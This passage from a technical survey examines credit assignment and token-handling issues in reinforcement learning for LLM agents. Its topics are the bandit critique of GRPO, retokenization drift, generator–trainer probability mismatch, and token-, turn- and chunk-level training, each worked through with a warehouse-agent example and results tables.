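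In the noisier setting, where the rejected runs included repeated actions and meaningless text, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons on simulated shopping, science and household tasks. Most gaps were small. On the shopping task, for example, DMPO's average reward was 0.666 against DPO's 0.641 for one model, and 0.643 against 0.637 for the other. Low values of $\gamma$ worked best with these noisy runs, and higher values worked best with those runs removed. The gains may therefore come mostly from giving less weight to bad late turns. The experiments did not vary how random the environment was, so they do not measure the effect of luck.

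### The bandit argument

A more basic objection is that training on tokens barely uses the MDP. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, examine the usual set-up for maths problems, in which the state is the prompt plus the model's own tokens and every token receives an equal share of the final reward. They argue that this is really a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice and one reward in a given context. The prompt is the context, the complete response is the choice, and generating tokens is just how the model builds that response.

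For plain text, treating the complete response as a single action does not limit what a policy can achieve. The model receives no outside information while it writes, so its next-token distributions together define a distribution over complete responses. Assigning credit to individual tokens could still make learning faster, but GRPO does not do this.

Samineni and colleagues then simplify GRPO's objective. They drop the drift penalty, assume that no probability has moved far enough for clipping to matter, and take the advantage out of the sum over tokens, since it is the same for the whole response. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group has only two different advantages. If a share $p$ of the responses is correct, these are

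$$\hat{A}^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

At the start of an update, the gradient for a group of $G$ responses $o_i$ with lengths $|o_i|$ is then

$$\frac{1}{G}\Big[\hat{A}^+ \sum_{\text{correct}} \frac{1}{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i) \;+\; \hat{A}^- \sum_{\text{incorrect}} \frac{1}{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i)\Big]$$

Supervised training on a response follows the same gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i)$. GRPO therefore amounts to supervised training on the model's own samples, with positive weights for correct responses and negative weights for incorrect ones.

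To test this, they replaced the advantages with equal weights, positive for correct responses and negative for incorrect ones, and called the method filtered supervised fine-tuning. They compared it with GRPO on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The figures are accuracies for two Qwen2.5 models:

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
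|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Filtered, correct and incorrect | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |
| Filtered, correct only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Filtered, incorrect only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |

The methods are very close on GSM8K. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 92.1%, PPO 91.8% and filtered training 91.5%, so PPO did not do better even though its learned value function can give tokens different advantages. On Countdown, the larger model scored 5.5 points higher with GRPO than with filtered training on both kinds of response. With about 1,000 test problems, chance in the choice of problems would not usually explain a gap that large, so "comparable" understates the difference on Countdown.

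The same derivation explains one way GRPO makes responses longer. Dividing by length spreads a failed response's penalty over its tokens, so longer failures are penalised less per token. With an advantage of −1.73, the penalty per token is 0.091 for a 19-token response and 0.0091 for a 190-token one. In the Countdown experiments, incorrect responses became much longer under the two methods that trained on both correct and incorrect responses, but not when training used only correct ones. Samineni and colleagues attribute this to equal credit combined with division by length. But the division alone is enough to cause the bias, and a trainer can leave it out while keeping equal credit.

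Their title overstates the case, because every policy gradient is a weighted sum of log-probability gradients, so the resemblance to supervised training is not specific to GRPO. Sampling from the current model, then raising the probability of successes and lowering that of failures, is essentially REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with rewards of +1 and −1. In *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from supervised learning instead. They train a model to predict whether its own answers are correct, and the gradient of their supervised loss includes a policy-gradient term.

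Sampling from the current model distinguishes reinforcement learning from ordinary supervised training. Nie (2026) argues in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that the source of the training states can matter as much as the form of the loss. In a small experiment, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples raised its GSM8K score from 44.8% to 47.2% and kept 99% of its performance on two other tests. Aggressive supervised training on a fixed dataset lowered the score to 42.0% and kept 83%. A milder supervised run reached 51.2% with no drop on the other tests, so a fixed dataset is not harmful in itself. For agents, the source of the states also determines which tool results appear in training. A warehouse agent that learns only from expert runs may never encounter the error message its own malformed calls would produce.

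### Why an agent's problem stays sequential

The bandit argument holds only if the state consists entirely of the model's own actions. In the warehouse example, the state includes the `8`, which the agent did not write. Suppose that at least five units are free in 60% of runs and nobody else places orders. An agent that chose all its tokens in advance could always reserve and succeed 60% of the time, or never reserve and succeed 40% of the time. An agent that chooses after reading the stock figure can succeed every time. Plain text generation has no such gap, because waiting brings no outside information.

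Any MDP with a fixed end can be written as a bandit by making the single choice a complete plan for what to do after each possible result. If the stock figure can be any whole number from 0 to 99 and the agent either reserves or refuses after each, there are $2^{100}$ such plans, about $10^{30}$. This form of the bandit view isn't specific to language models, and it hides the useful fact that the agent can learn the decision after `8` separately from the decision after `4`.

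Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *SeeUPO*. If a whole response counts as one action, they treat a single-turn task as a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task as a true MDP.

The algebra of Samineni and colleagues still applies to agents, however. With the tool results masked, GRPO still gives every generated token in a run the same advantage, and its gradient is still a weighted sum of log-probability gradients. Their conclusion is therefore correct about GRPO, though not about the decision problem an agent faces.

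The mismatch appears in the baseline. In the run divided up above, the expected return at the start is 0.60, so a success has an advantage of +0.40 before any division by the standard deviation. GRPO assigns this +0.40 to all 19 tokens, although only 0.15 came from the agent's choice and 0.25 was luck. A baseline that used the stock figure would be 0.80 after the result `8` and 0.40 after `4`, but the group average is the same after either result.

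Hu and colleagues analyse this error, $V(s_t) - V(s_0)$. In a plain policy gradient without discounting, it adds noise but no bias, for the same reason that subtracting any baseline adds no bias. With PPO's clipping, it can bias the update, because clipping depends on the sign and size of each advantage, so the error's contributions to the gradient no longer cancel. They prove that GRPO then loses PPO's guarantee that each update improves the policy. That guarantee requires a perfect value function, which no real trainer has, so the difference is smaller in practice than in theory. Hu and colleagues propose an alternative that works turn by turn.

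Equal credit can still train good agents. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) used only the final outcome to train a Qwen3-14B agent on AppWorld's app tasks, in which the agent writes and runs code over many steps. The share of tasks it completed rose by more than 50 percentage points, which put it first on the benchmark's leaderboard. The main difficulties the paper identifies are keeping both successes and failures in each group and keeping the policy varied as it trains repeatedly on the same limited set of tasks.

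## When the tokens trained on are not the tokens sampled

To compute the policy gradient, the trainer needs each token the model sampled and the context in which the model sampled it. The text of a run does not determine either, because several token sequences can spell the same text. If software turns the generated tokens into text and then splits that text into tokens again, the new sequence can differ from the original, which is called retokenization drift.

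### One call, two spellings

Suppose the vocabulary contains `re` and `serve(` as well as `reserve(`. After the result `8`, the warehouse agent generates `reserve(` with probability 0.80 and `re` with probability 0.02, and `serve(` always follows `re`. The warehouse makes the same reservation either way, but in the token-level model `reserve(` and `re` are different actions that lead to different states.

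Take a successful run with an advantage of +0.58 in which the model sampled `re`. The trainer's gradient on the two tokens' scores depends on which spelling it receives:

| Token the trainer uses | Gradient on `reserve(` | Gradient on `re` |
|---|---|---|
| `re`, as sampled | −0.46 | +0.57 |
| `reserve(`, after re-encoding | +0.12 | −0.01 |

Re-encoding reverses both signs. Its average effect depends on how often the model samples an unusual spelling, and here it is much smaller because the model rarely samples `re`. If both spellings have a true advantage of +0.15, re-encoding changes the expected gradient from 0.120 to 0.123 on `reserve(` and from 0.003 to 0 on `re`.

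### How agent software loses the tokens

Most harnesses exchange text messages with the server that runs the model. The harness resends the whole conversation with each call. The server applies a chat template, which adds markers between speakers' messages, and tokenizes the result. He et al. found three ways the model's earlier response can end up as different tokens from the ones it sampled.

The template may render a whole conversation differently from the same messages taken one at a time. It can add a newline between messages or leave out a marker. Qwen's template, for example, sometimes removes the marker that opens an earlier passage of reasoning. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a terminal agent with a worse version of this problem. Its harness sends every tool result as a user message, and the template deletes reasoning that precedes the latest user message.

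The tokenizer may also split unchanged text at different points. In He and colleagues' example, the model samples "having" as `h` and `aving`, but the next prompt contains `hav` and `ing`.

Finally, many harnesses parse a tool call into a name and arguments, then write it out again for the next prompt, sometimes repairing invalid syntax. The model might generate `reserve(7,2)`, but the next prompt would contain `reserve(7, 2)`.

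Templates and parsers usually change the text itself, unlike the "having" kind of drift, which leaves it intact. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) constructed a few test cases and found that reapplying a template preserved the text in two of six, while rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine.

In all three cases, the model generated its next response from the altered prompt. The model sampled `h` `aving` and later read `hav` `ing`, so no single token sequence is correct for the whole run. As with a summary, the trainer has to score each response under the prompt that produced it.

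### Remedies and their costs

The table applies five methods to the "having" example.

| Method | Tokens trained on | Context for scoring the next response | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encode the final text | `hav` `ing` | `hav` `ing` | The model did not sample these tokens |
| Train each call separately | `h` `aving` | `hav` `ing` | Repeats computation |
| Merge calls only if the tokens match | `h` `aving` | `hav` `ing` | Repeats some computation |
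| Substitute stored tokens after generation | `h` `aving` | `h` `aving` | The model received a different context |
| Carry token identifiers throughout | `h` `aving` | `h` `aving`, as received | Needs control over how prompts are built |

Training each call separately is always correct but can take much more computation. If a run has 30 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the run is 30,000 tokens long as one sequence and 465,000 as 30 separate ones. Agent Lightning v1.0 avoids much of this repetition by merging calls whose tokens match exactly and keeping the rest separate, so drift adds computation but does not corrupt the data. A trainer can reduce the computation further by storing the calls as a tree, with each shared beginning stored once. This gives the same result as training the calls separately but requires extensive changes to the training software.

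The frameworks AReaL and verl Uni-Agent keep the sampled tokens and put them back wherever the text of a later prompt matches, which allows more merging. He et al. object that the model produced its next response after reading `hav` `ing`, while the trainer computes that response's probability after `h` `aving`.

Their objection also applies to part of the method in *T1*. At each boundary between turns, the software first looks for an exact match, then for one that ignores up to 96 tokens at the end of the prompt and 16 at the end of the response. If neither check succeeds but the text matches, it keeps the sampled tokens and discards the re-encoded copy. An audit of 1,402 samples found no re-encoded tokens among those contributing to the loss. But the audit did not count later responses whose context had changed, because Yang and colleagues regard such re-encodings as harmless.

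Keeping the same token identifiers from sampling through training avoids this conflict. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that sends token identifiers to the model and receives them back. It tokenizes only new messages, such as tool results, and appends them to the stored sequence, so the model receives exactly the tokens the trainer will use. The paper says this makes training more stable, but its component tests don't check that claim, because they measure the speed of other features.

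A harness that handles only text needs an intermediary. *Miles v0.1* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a training system with a server between the harness and the model. The harness sends its full message history as usual. The server reuses its stored tokens for the part of the history that matches what it has stored, and tokenizes only the rest.

The matching is difficult because many harnesses alter the model's messages before returning them. They may reorder a call's JSON or drop the reasoning. *Miles v0.1* therefore offers several levels of strictness. Its loosest built-in setting compares only the speaker and the visible text, ignoring tool calls. If the model generated `reserve(7, 20)` and the harness corrected it to `reserve(7, 2)`, the server would keep the 20 under this setting. The trainer would then use a history containing a call the agent never made, and no error message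 would appear.

The server also has to know each model's template and parser. The developers check that prompts only grow from turn to turn, first without a model and then with a live one, because a template can pass the first test and still fail with a real parser. For a model they have not checked, the server issues a warning and uses a generic method.

Token-preserving training can also create a small mismatch between training and deployment. If the finished agent runs in software that exchanges text rather than tokens, it will receive re-encoded prompts that it never received in training. The mismatch probably matters little when it affects a word like "having", but it could matter more when a template deletes earlier reasoning.

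### Does drift destabilise training?

Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most direct report of damage in *AT2PO*. When they tried to reproduce Tree-GRPO, an existing method for training search agents, runs with Qwen3 models often collapsed early. The published code turned responses into text, joined them with the search results and tokenized everything again before training. When they kept the sampled tokens instead, training on Qwen3-4B remained stable, with no collapse in the size of the gradients or the variety of the model's outputs.

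This is good evidence that something in the text-based pipeline was harmful. However, Zong and colleagues do not report how many tokens changed, so the harm could have come from a few respelled words or from a larger difference between the two pipelines.

Dong and Qin measured the effect of respelling alone. They started from one checkpoint of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that was learning to add three-digit numbers, and took a batch of eight rollouts. They computed one update from the sampled tokens and another after splitting some tokens in two, for example "The" into `T` and `he`. The text, rewards and advantages were identical. They measured the distance between the updates $\Delta W$ relative to their average length:

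$$c = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_{\text{sampled}} - \Delta W_{\text{split}} \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \Delta W_{\text{sampled}} \rVert + \lVert \Delta W_{\text{split}} \rVert\big)}$$

To judge its size, they divided the average of $c$ by the same measure for an update on a different batch. A ratio of 1 means splitting the tokens changed the update as much as replacing the data did. The right-hand column gives the same ratio for the plain gradient, before the optimiser turns it into a parameter change.

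| Tokens split | Ratio for the update | Ratio for the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One per rollout, at random | 0.556 | 0.426 |
| One per rollout, the earliest possible | 0.715 | 0.614 |
| One per rollout, the latest possible | 0.433 | 0.268 |
| About a third of all tokens | 0.945 | 0.972 |

One token per rollout is about one in 25 here, so a small edit had a large effect. The comparison is generous, though, because updates from different batches of eight already differ greatly, with a cosine similarity of only 0.31. The shifts also pointed slightly in the same direction from batch to batch. For one random split per rollout, their alignment was 0.037, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.011 for shifts caused by changing the batch. The effect could therefore accumulate over many batches, although Dong and Qin did not test whether the direction stays the same during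 training.

Ordinary re-encoding changes far fewer tokens. Dong and Qin sampled new rollouts from four models on addition and on GSM8K's school maths problems, converted them to text and tokenized them again. This changed up to 5.2% of rollouts but at most 0.08% of tokens. Both maximums came from Qwen2.5-0.5B on the maths problems, and in every other setting at most 0.39% of rollouts changed. Most of the changes joined two tokens the model sampled separately, which is the reverse of the split in the experiment.

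Drift also rarely arose at the boundary between a call and its result. Using the calculator annotations in GSM8K's solutions as tool calls, they compared encoding the whole text at once with encoding the model's and the tool's parts separately. The tokens differed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, each time because the tokenizer had joined an equals sign to the decimal point or minus sign of the result.

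They also trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. Both models in a pair used the same fixed set of rollouts, one with the sampled tokens and the other with a tenth of them split. The model trained on the sampled tokens had higher final accuracy in 14 pairs. The mean difference in accuracy was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero. Changing only the order of the data between two otherwise identical runs produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

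Dong and Qin's preregistered plan excluded pairs in which the model trained on sampled tokens scored below 10%. Under that rule the difference is 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But the rule removes pairs because that model did badly, and the other model had won both excluded pairs. Dong and Qin sensibly give priority to the result for all 18 pairs.

Splitting a tenth of the tokens is at least 125 times as much drift as their audit found, and even that did not clearly lower average accuracy. Respelled words are therefore unlikely to cause sudden collapse on their own, unless agents in long runs produce many more of them. Dropped reasoning and rewritten calls are more plausible causes because they change what the model reads. However, in Zong and colleagues' runs, each update affected the rollouts used for the next, so a small error could compound, which could not happen with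 the other study's fixed set of rollouts. Preserving the tokens is still the safer choice, but supporting the general claim that drift destabilises training requires measured drift rates from real agent runs.

### The same tokens, different probabilities

Even when a trainer has exactly the tokens that were sampled, it may compute different probabilities for them. Most systems generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and train with another. The formal model has a single policy $\pi_\theta$, but the two programs differ in how they round numbers, which low-level routines they use and how they group requests. With the same parameters and context, one might give the `2` in `reserve(7, 2)` a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.89. The gap widens when generation continues with old parameters while the trainer updates them.

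The standard correction is an importance ratio. Let $\mu$ be the probabilities in the program that generated the rollout. Weighting each token by $\pi_\theta / \mu$ cancels $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{\mu(a \mid c)}\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\big]$$

This corrects the choice made in one context, but the two programs also differ in how often they reach each context. An exact correction for a run would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, and a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000. Trainers therefore commonly use a separate ratio for each token and limit its size. By default, *Miles v0.1* caps the weight at 2. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.05, the ratio is 5 and the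 weight is 2. Another setting drops such tokens. Both settings reduce noise but add some bias.

The ratio cannot undo retokenization drift, because it compares two probabilities of the same token sequence. Dong and Qin prove a stronger result for a small model of text with two letters, `a` and `b`. One policy picks a whole two-letter string as a single token, the other picks one letter at a time, and both start with the same probabilities for every string. If the sampled string is `ab`, updating the first policy changes the odds of `ba` against `bb`, unless the two were equally likely. Updating the second policy leaves those odds unchanged, because they depend only on its choice after an initial `b`, which this run never reached. Only a weight of zero makes the two policies agree after the update. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose parameters affect many contexts at once, but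 all five training objectives they tried on a real model left a substantial difference.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router activates a few of the model's many subnetworks, or experts, for each token, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones. The generator might use experts 2 and 7 while the trainer uses 2 and 8, so training would update expert 8 using a token it did not help produce. Routing replay records the generator's selection and makes the trainer use it. In *T1*, combining replay with training on the exact sampled tokens reduced the average gap between the generator's and trainer's log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013. Yang and colleagues did not test the two separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

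Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Router Drift Control* that replay has a drawback. If the updated router would now choose expert 8 for a token, replay prevents that expert from learning from it. Their alternative discards the 8% of responses on which the two programs differ most in their use of experts, and applies capped ratios to the rest. When generation and training ran at the same time, this raised the best accuracy on two sets of competition maths problems by an average of 5.5 percentage points over capped ratios alone and 4.5 points over replay.

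Matching routines can also make the two programs agree exactly. *Miles v0.1* has a mode that uses them, and the difference in the sampled tokens' log-probabilities is then zero. Generation is slower in this mode, which supports only two small dense Qwen3 models. The mode also doesn't correct for tokens sampled with older parameters, so a system that generates and trains at the same time still needs the ratio.

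## Token, turn or tool call as the unit of decision

A language model generates one token at a time, but a trainer can treat a whole turn as a single action. The choice affects learning, mainly through how far back an algorithm has to carry a reward and how finely it can divide the credit. It does not change which agent is best, because any turn-level process has a token-level counterpart that ranks all policies in the same order.

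In the warehouse run, each turn before the final answer contains one tool call, so the turn and the tool call are the same unit. They differ when a turn contains parallel calls. A turn that requests `stock(7)` and `stock(9)` together is one action if the unit is the turn, as it is in most methods, and two if the unit is the tool call.

### The same process at two scales

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, start from an MDP in which each turn is an action and $\gamma$ is the discount per turn. To build the token-level version, they pad every turn with blank tokens to a fixed length $L$ and make each token an action. The state is the turn-level state plus the tokens so far in the current turn. The environment responds and gives the turn's reward only after the turn's last token. The discount per token is $\gamma^{1/L}$, so $L$ tokens are discounted as much as one turn.

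They state that any policy that writes token by token then has the same value in both versions. This is exact if $\gamma = 1$. Otherwise the token-level reward arrives $L-1$ tokens after the turn begins, and the values at the start of each turn differ by a factor:

$$\tilde V(s) = \gamma^{(L-1)/L}\, V(s)$$

The factor is the same for every state and policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In the warehouse run, the longest turn has 11 tokens. With $\gamma = 0.9$ per turn, the returns from the start of the three turns are 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 at the turn level. At the token level they are 0.74, 0.82 and 0.91, each 0.909 times the turn-level return.

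The padding matters only with a discount. Without padding, a long turn would then lose more of its value than a short one, which is the discrepancy that POAD removes. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proves that the two versions have the same return without padding if $\gamma = 1$ and they share the same rewards and stopping rules. The environment must also not change until the turn is over. If stock can change while the agent is still writing, the turn-level transition has to include the time the turn takes.

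### How far a reward has to travel

Many algorithms learn a value function, or critic, by updating each step's value from the value of the next step. At first, a reward at the end of the run changes only the last step's value, and later updates carry its effect back to earlier steps. In the warehouse run, that effect has to pass through 19 steps if each token is a step, but three if each turn is. For a run with 20 turns of 500 tokens each, the numbers are 10,000 and 20.

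PPO usually shortens the journey by adding up several changes in the critic's predictions. Without a discount, the change at step $t$ and the resulting advantage estimate are

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise but relies more on the critic. If $\lambda$ is 0.95 per token, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.006. If it is 0.95 per turn, a change five turns later has a weight of 0.77.

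Zhou and colleagues use both units in a hierarchy. A critic learns the value of whole turns from stored rollouts, including those of older policies. The policy then learns to write each turn token by token, with the critic's estimate of the turn's advantage as its reward. This second step needs no tool calls, so after the result `8`, the trainer could sample a hundred possible next turns and score them with the critic.

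They also derive a worst-case bound on the error in the estimated advantages. The bound for a token-level critic is higher by a factor of about $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, or 7.6 for 64-token turns and $\gamma = 0.95$. The actual errors may differ by much less.

In their experiments, a small GPT-2 model played Twenty Questions with 157 possible words. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach a score that the hierarchical method reached with fewer than 1,000. But PPO discarded its data after each round of updates, while the other method reused it, so the hundredfold gain does not measure the effect of the unit of decision alone. CHAI, an earlier method that also used whole turns and stored data, only picked the best of five turns from a frozen policy. It learned faster at first but often ended with a lower score.

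### Chunks and steps

Of the 19 tokens in the warehouse run, 17 change nothing outside the context. *Let It Flow*, the report on the ROME model, gives this as a reason not to treat tokens as decisions. It also rejects treating the entire run as a single action, because that combines many separate decisions.

The actions in its "chunked MDP" are therefore the same chunks it uses for discounting, each usually ending in a tool call. The state is the complete history before the chunk, and the transition includes the tool's response.

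The trainer also applies two corrections to whole chunks. The first adjusts for a policy that has changed since it generated the rollout. For a chunk $c$ with $|c|$ tokens, it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\rho_c = \left(\prod_{t \in c} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid c_t)}\right)^{1/|c|}$$

Here $c_t$ is the context of token $t$. The trainer applies this weight only to chunks from unsuccessful rollouts and caps it at 1. The second correction is a mask that drops a chunk if the training program gives its tokens much higher probabilities than the generating program did, meaning that the geometric mean of the per-token probability ratios exceeds a threshold.

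Suppose the threshold is 2 and the two programs assign the same probabilities to the first four tokens of `reserve(7, 2)`, but the training program gives the fifth three times the probability. A token-level mask would drop the fifth token. The geometric mean of the chunk's probability ratios is $3^{1/5} \approx 1.25$, so the chunk-level mask keeps all five. This way, one odd token doesn't leave a gap in the update to a call. But the probability of the whole call still differs by a factor of 3, which the geometric mean understates.

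Chunk boundaries are also convenient places to restart a hard task. The trainer replays the first part of a successful run and lets the agent continue from there. Once the agent can finish from a late point, the trainer moves the starting point earlier. In the warehouse, an agent could first practise making the reservation after someone else had checked the stock. On one task where ordinary sampling produced only failures, this method produced successes, and the agent later solved the task from the beginning.

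ROME solved 57.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.3% for Qwen3-Coder, a model of the same size. That gain reflects the whole training pipeline, which included about 800 billion tokens of further pretraining, so it is weak evidence for using chunks as the unit of decision.

Agent-R1's step-level MDP also treats a complete response as one action, but its state is the current prompt rather than the full history. Each step can have its own reward. Larger units are convenient here because the context does not change while the model writes a response.

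### Updating the last turn first

SeeUPO, the turn-by-turn method of Hu and colleagues, is meant to restore the guarantee of steady improvement that GRPO loses, without the perfect critic that PPO would need.

One method treats each turn as if a separate agent had written it, with all agents sharing the final reward. The trainer updates the agent for the last turn first, then works back to the first turn, so each agent can adapt to the improved agents that follow it. This is backward induction, the standard way to solve a game by starting with its final move.

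The method updates turns from last to first, starting with an advantage equal to the rollout's reward minus its group's average. After updating each turn, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the turn's new probability to its old one and uses the product for the preceding turn. Suppose one of four warehouse rollouts fails because it reserves three units, so its advantage is −0.75. If the update makes that reservation 20% less likely and leaves the answer's probability unchanged, the stock check before it gets an advantage of −0.60. The check is penalised less because the mistake that followed it has become less likely.

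The proof requires a separate policy for each turn. A language model uses the same parameters for every turn, so an update for the first turn can undo part of an earlier update for the last turn. Hu and colleagues argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently in each turn, but this is an assumption. The formal policies also have no separate term for tool results. This is a better fit for a sandbox that always responds to the same calls in the same way than for a warehouse where other customers can affect the results.

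They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld and on BFCL v4, a test of tool calls over several turns. The scores are average success rates over four attempts. GSPO is related to GRPO and corrects the probability of a whole sequence at once.

| Training | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 35.1% | 43.8% |
| GRPO | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| GSPO | 32.9% | 45.8% |
| SeeUPO | 63.6% | 58.0% |
| SeeUPO, first turn updated first | 56.1% | 54.3% |
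| SeeUPO, random order | 33.3% | 51.3% |
| SeeUPO, advantages not normalised | 39.9% | 54.3% |

The order of updates clearly mattered, as the theory predicts. The last row fits the theory less well, because that version has the same guarantee but did no better than GRPO on AppWorld. The version that normalises within each group lacks the guarantee, yet it scored 62.4% and 58.2%, almost the same as the full method. The guarantee therefore explains only part of the gain. Training took about 1.5 times as long per step as with the other methods, though on half as many processors as PPO.

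### Where the signal lies within a turn

The result of a turn can depend on a single token, such as the quantity in a reservation, and a turn-level method does not distinguish that token from the rest. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, agree that few tokens affect the environment, but they keep the token as the unit and change its weight in the training update. Their agents write reasoning and then an action in a marked block. Before training, the action blocks contained 2.6% to 15.3% of the generated tokens, depending on the task and model, so with equal weights most of the update comes from reasoning.

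To find where the useful signal lies, they compute an "energy" for each token position from the scores $f_{t,v}$ that a frozen copy of the model gives to every possible next token $v$:

$$E_t = -\log \sum_v e^{f_{t,v}}$$

They interpret high energy as uncertainty. For each prompt, they compare the average energy with how much the reward varies between rollouts. For a 3-billion-parameter model playing Sokoban, the rank correlation between the two was 0.54 for action tokens and close to zero for reasoning tokens.

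This evidence is narrow because the reported correlation covers only one task and model. Energy is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because adding 10 to every score lowers the energy by 10 without changing any probability. Reasoning may still cause the outcome. If the warehouse agent reasons its way to the wrong quantity, the `3` in its call may be almost certain by the time the agent writes it.

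Their method, ActFocus, gives reasoning tokens a weight $\alpha$ below 1 and action tokens a weight of at least 1, with more for high energy. In the Sokoban runs, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 raises the action tokens' share of the total weight from 3.9% to about 29%, even without the energy term. The table shows success rates at the end of PPO training:

| Task and model size | Share of action tokens | Equal weights | ActFocus |
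|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 3.9% | 26.2% | 37.5% |
| FrozenLake, 3B | 2.6% | 16.6% | 27.0% |
| Sudoku, 1.5B | 14.2% | 81.2% | 95.7% |
| Sudoku, 0.5B | 15.3% | 16.2% | 81.4% |
| WebShop, 3B | 7.3% | 22.7% | 36.7% |

On WebShop, where the agent has to buy a product that matches a request, lower weights for reasoning raised success to 29.7% without using energy. The best energy setting raised it to 39.8%, and a stronger one lowered it to 25.4%. Removing all training signal from the reasoning eventually made training collapse. The agent has to learn to compare products, and it does that in its reasoning.

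### One failed reservation, credited by token and by turn

Suppose that in a warehouse rollout the agent checks the stock, receives `8`, generates `reserve(7, 3)` and reports the result. The verifier returns 0. The critic's value is 0.60 at the start and 0.80 after the `8`, as in the earlier division of a return into luck and skill. It rises to 0.845 after `reserve(` and 0.855 after the item number, because the agent has avoided other mistakes, then falls to 0 after the `3`.

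The table gives the credit for each token with no discount and $\lambda = 0$. The last two columns combine the levels. "Average" is the mean of the turn and token credits, as in HyGAE, the method of Zhang and colleagues. "Centred" follows *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which starts with the turn's credit and adds each token's difference from the average token in that turn:

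$$A_{t,i} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \beta\,\big(A_{t,i}^{\text{token}} - \bar A_t^{\text{token}}\big)$$

Here $t$ is the turn, $i$ the token and $\beta = 1$.

| Tokens | By rollout | By turn | By token | Average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `stock(` and `7` | −0.60 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| `)`, then result `8` | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.33 |
| `reserve(` | −0.60 | −0.80 | +0.045 | −0.38 | −0.60 |
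| `7` | −0.60 | −0.80 | +0.01 | −0.40 | −0.63 |
| `,` | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| `3` | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.855 | −0.83 | −1.50 |
| `)` | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| Final answer | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assigning credit by rollout penalises the correct stock check. Assigning it by turn spares the check and the answer but penalises the whole reservation, including the correct tool and item. Assigning it by token puts almost all the blame on the `3`. The combined methods penalise the whole call, but the `3` about twice as much as the rest. The stock check's +0.20 is due to luck, and assigning credit by turn or by token does not remove it.

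Turn-level and token-level training differ less in their updates than in their credits, because the gradient multiplies each credit by one minus the token's probability. If the policy generates `reserve(` with probability 0.9 and `3` with probability 0.05, turn-level credit gives gradients of −0.08 for `reserve(` and −0.76 for `3`. Token-level credit gives +0.0045 and −0.81. So in a short call, turn-level training still mainly changes the quantity.

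The difference grows if the turn also contains 200 tokens of reasoning. If these tokens have an average probability of 0.9 and each receives a credit of −0.80, their gradients sum to −16, compared with −0.76 for the mistake, and much of that sum is noise.

Token-level credit has a different weakness. It needs a critic whose prediction falls as soon as the model generates the wrong token. Suppose the prediction falls only after the warehouse returns `reserved 3`. With $\lambda = 0$, the closing bracket then receives the negative advantage. The model was almost certain to generate that bracket, so the update changes almost nothing. A higher $\lambda$ passes much of the negative advantage back to the `3`. Turn-level credit avoids the problem because it uses only the critic's values at the boundaries between turns.

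### What happens when only the credit changes

Comparisons between papers rarely isolate the effect of the unit of decision. Zhou and colleagues also changed how much data the trainer reused, the ROME developers changed the discount and both corrections, and Hu and colleagues changed the order of updates. Experiments that vary credit assignment within one algorithm are more informative.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes such an experiment, which starts from a measurement of one search agent's critic over 2,048 rollouts. In the median rollout, differences between turns made up 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions. This would be expected if most new information arrives with tool results, but a critic that had not learned to distinguish tokens within a turn would show the same pattern.

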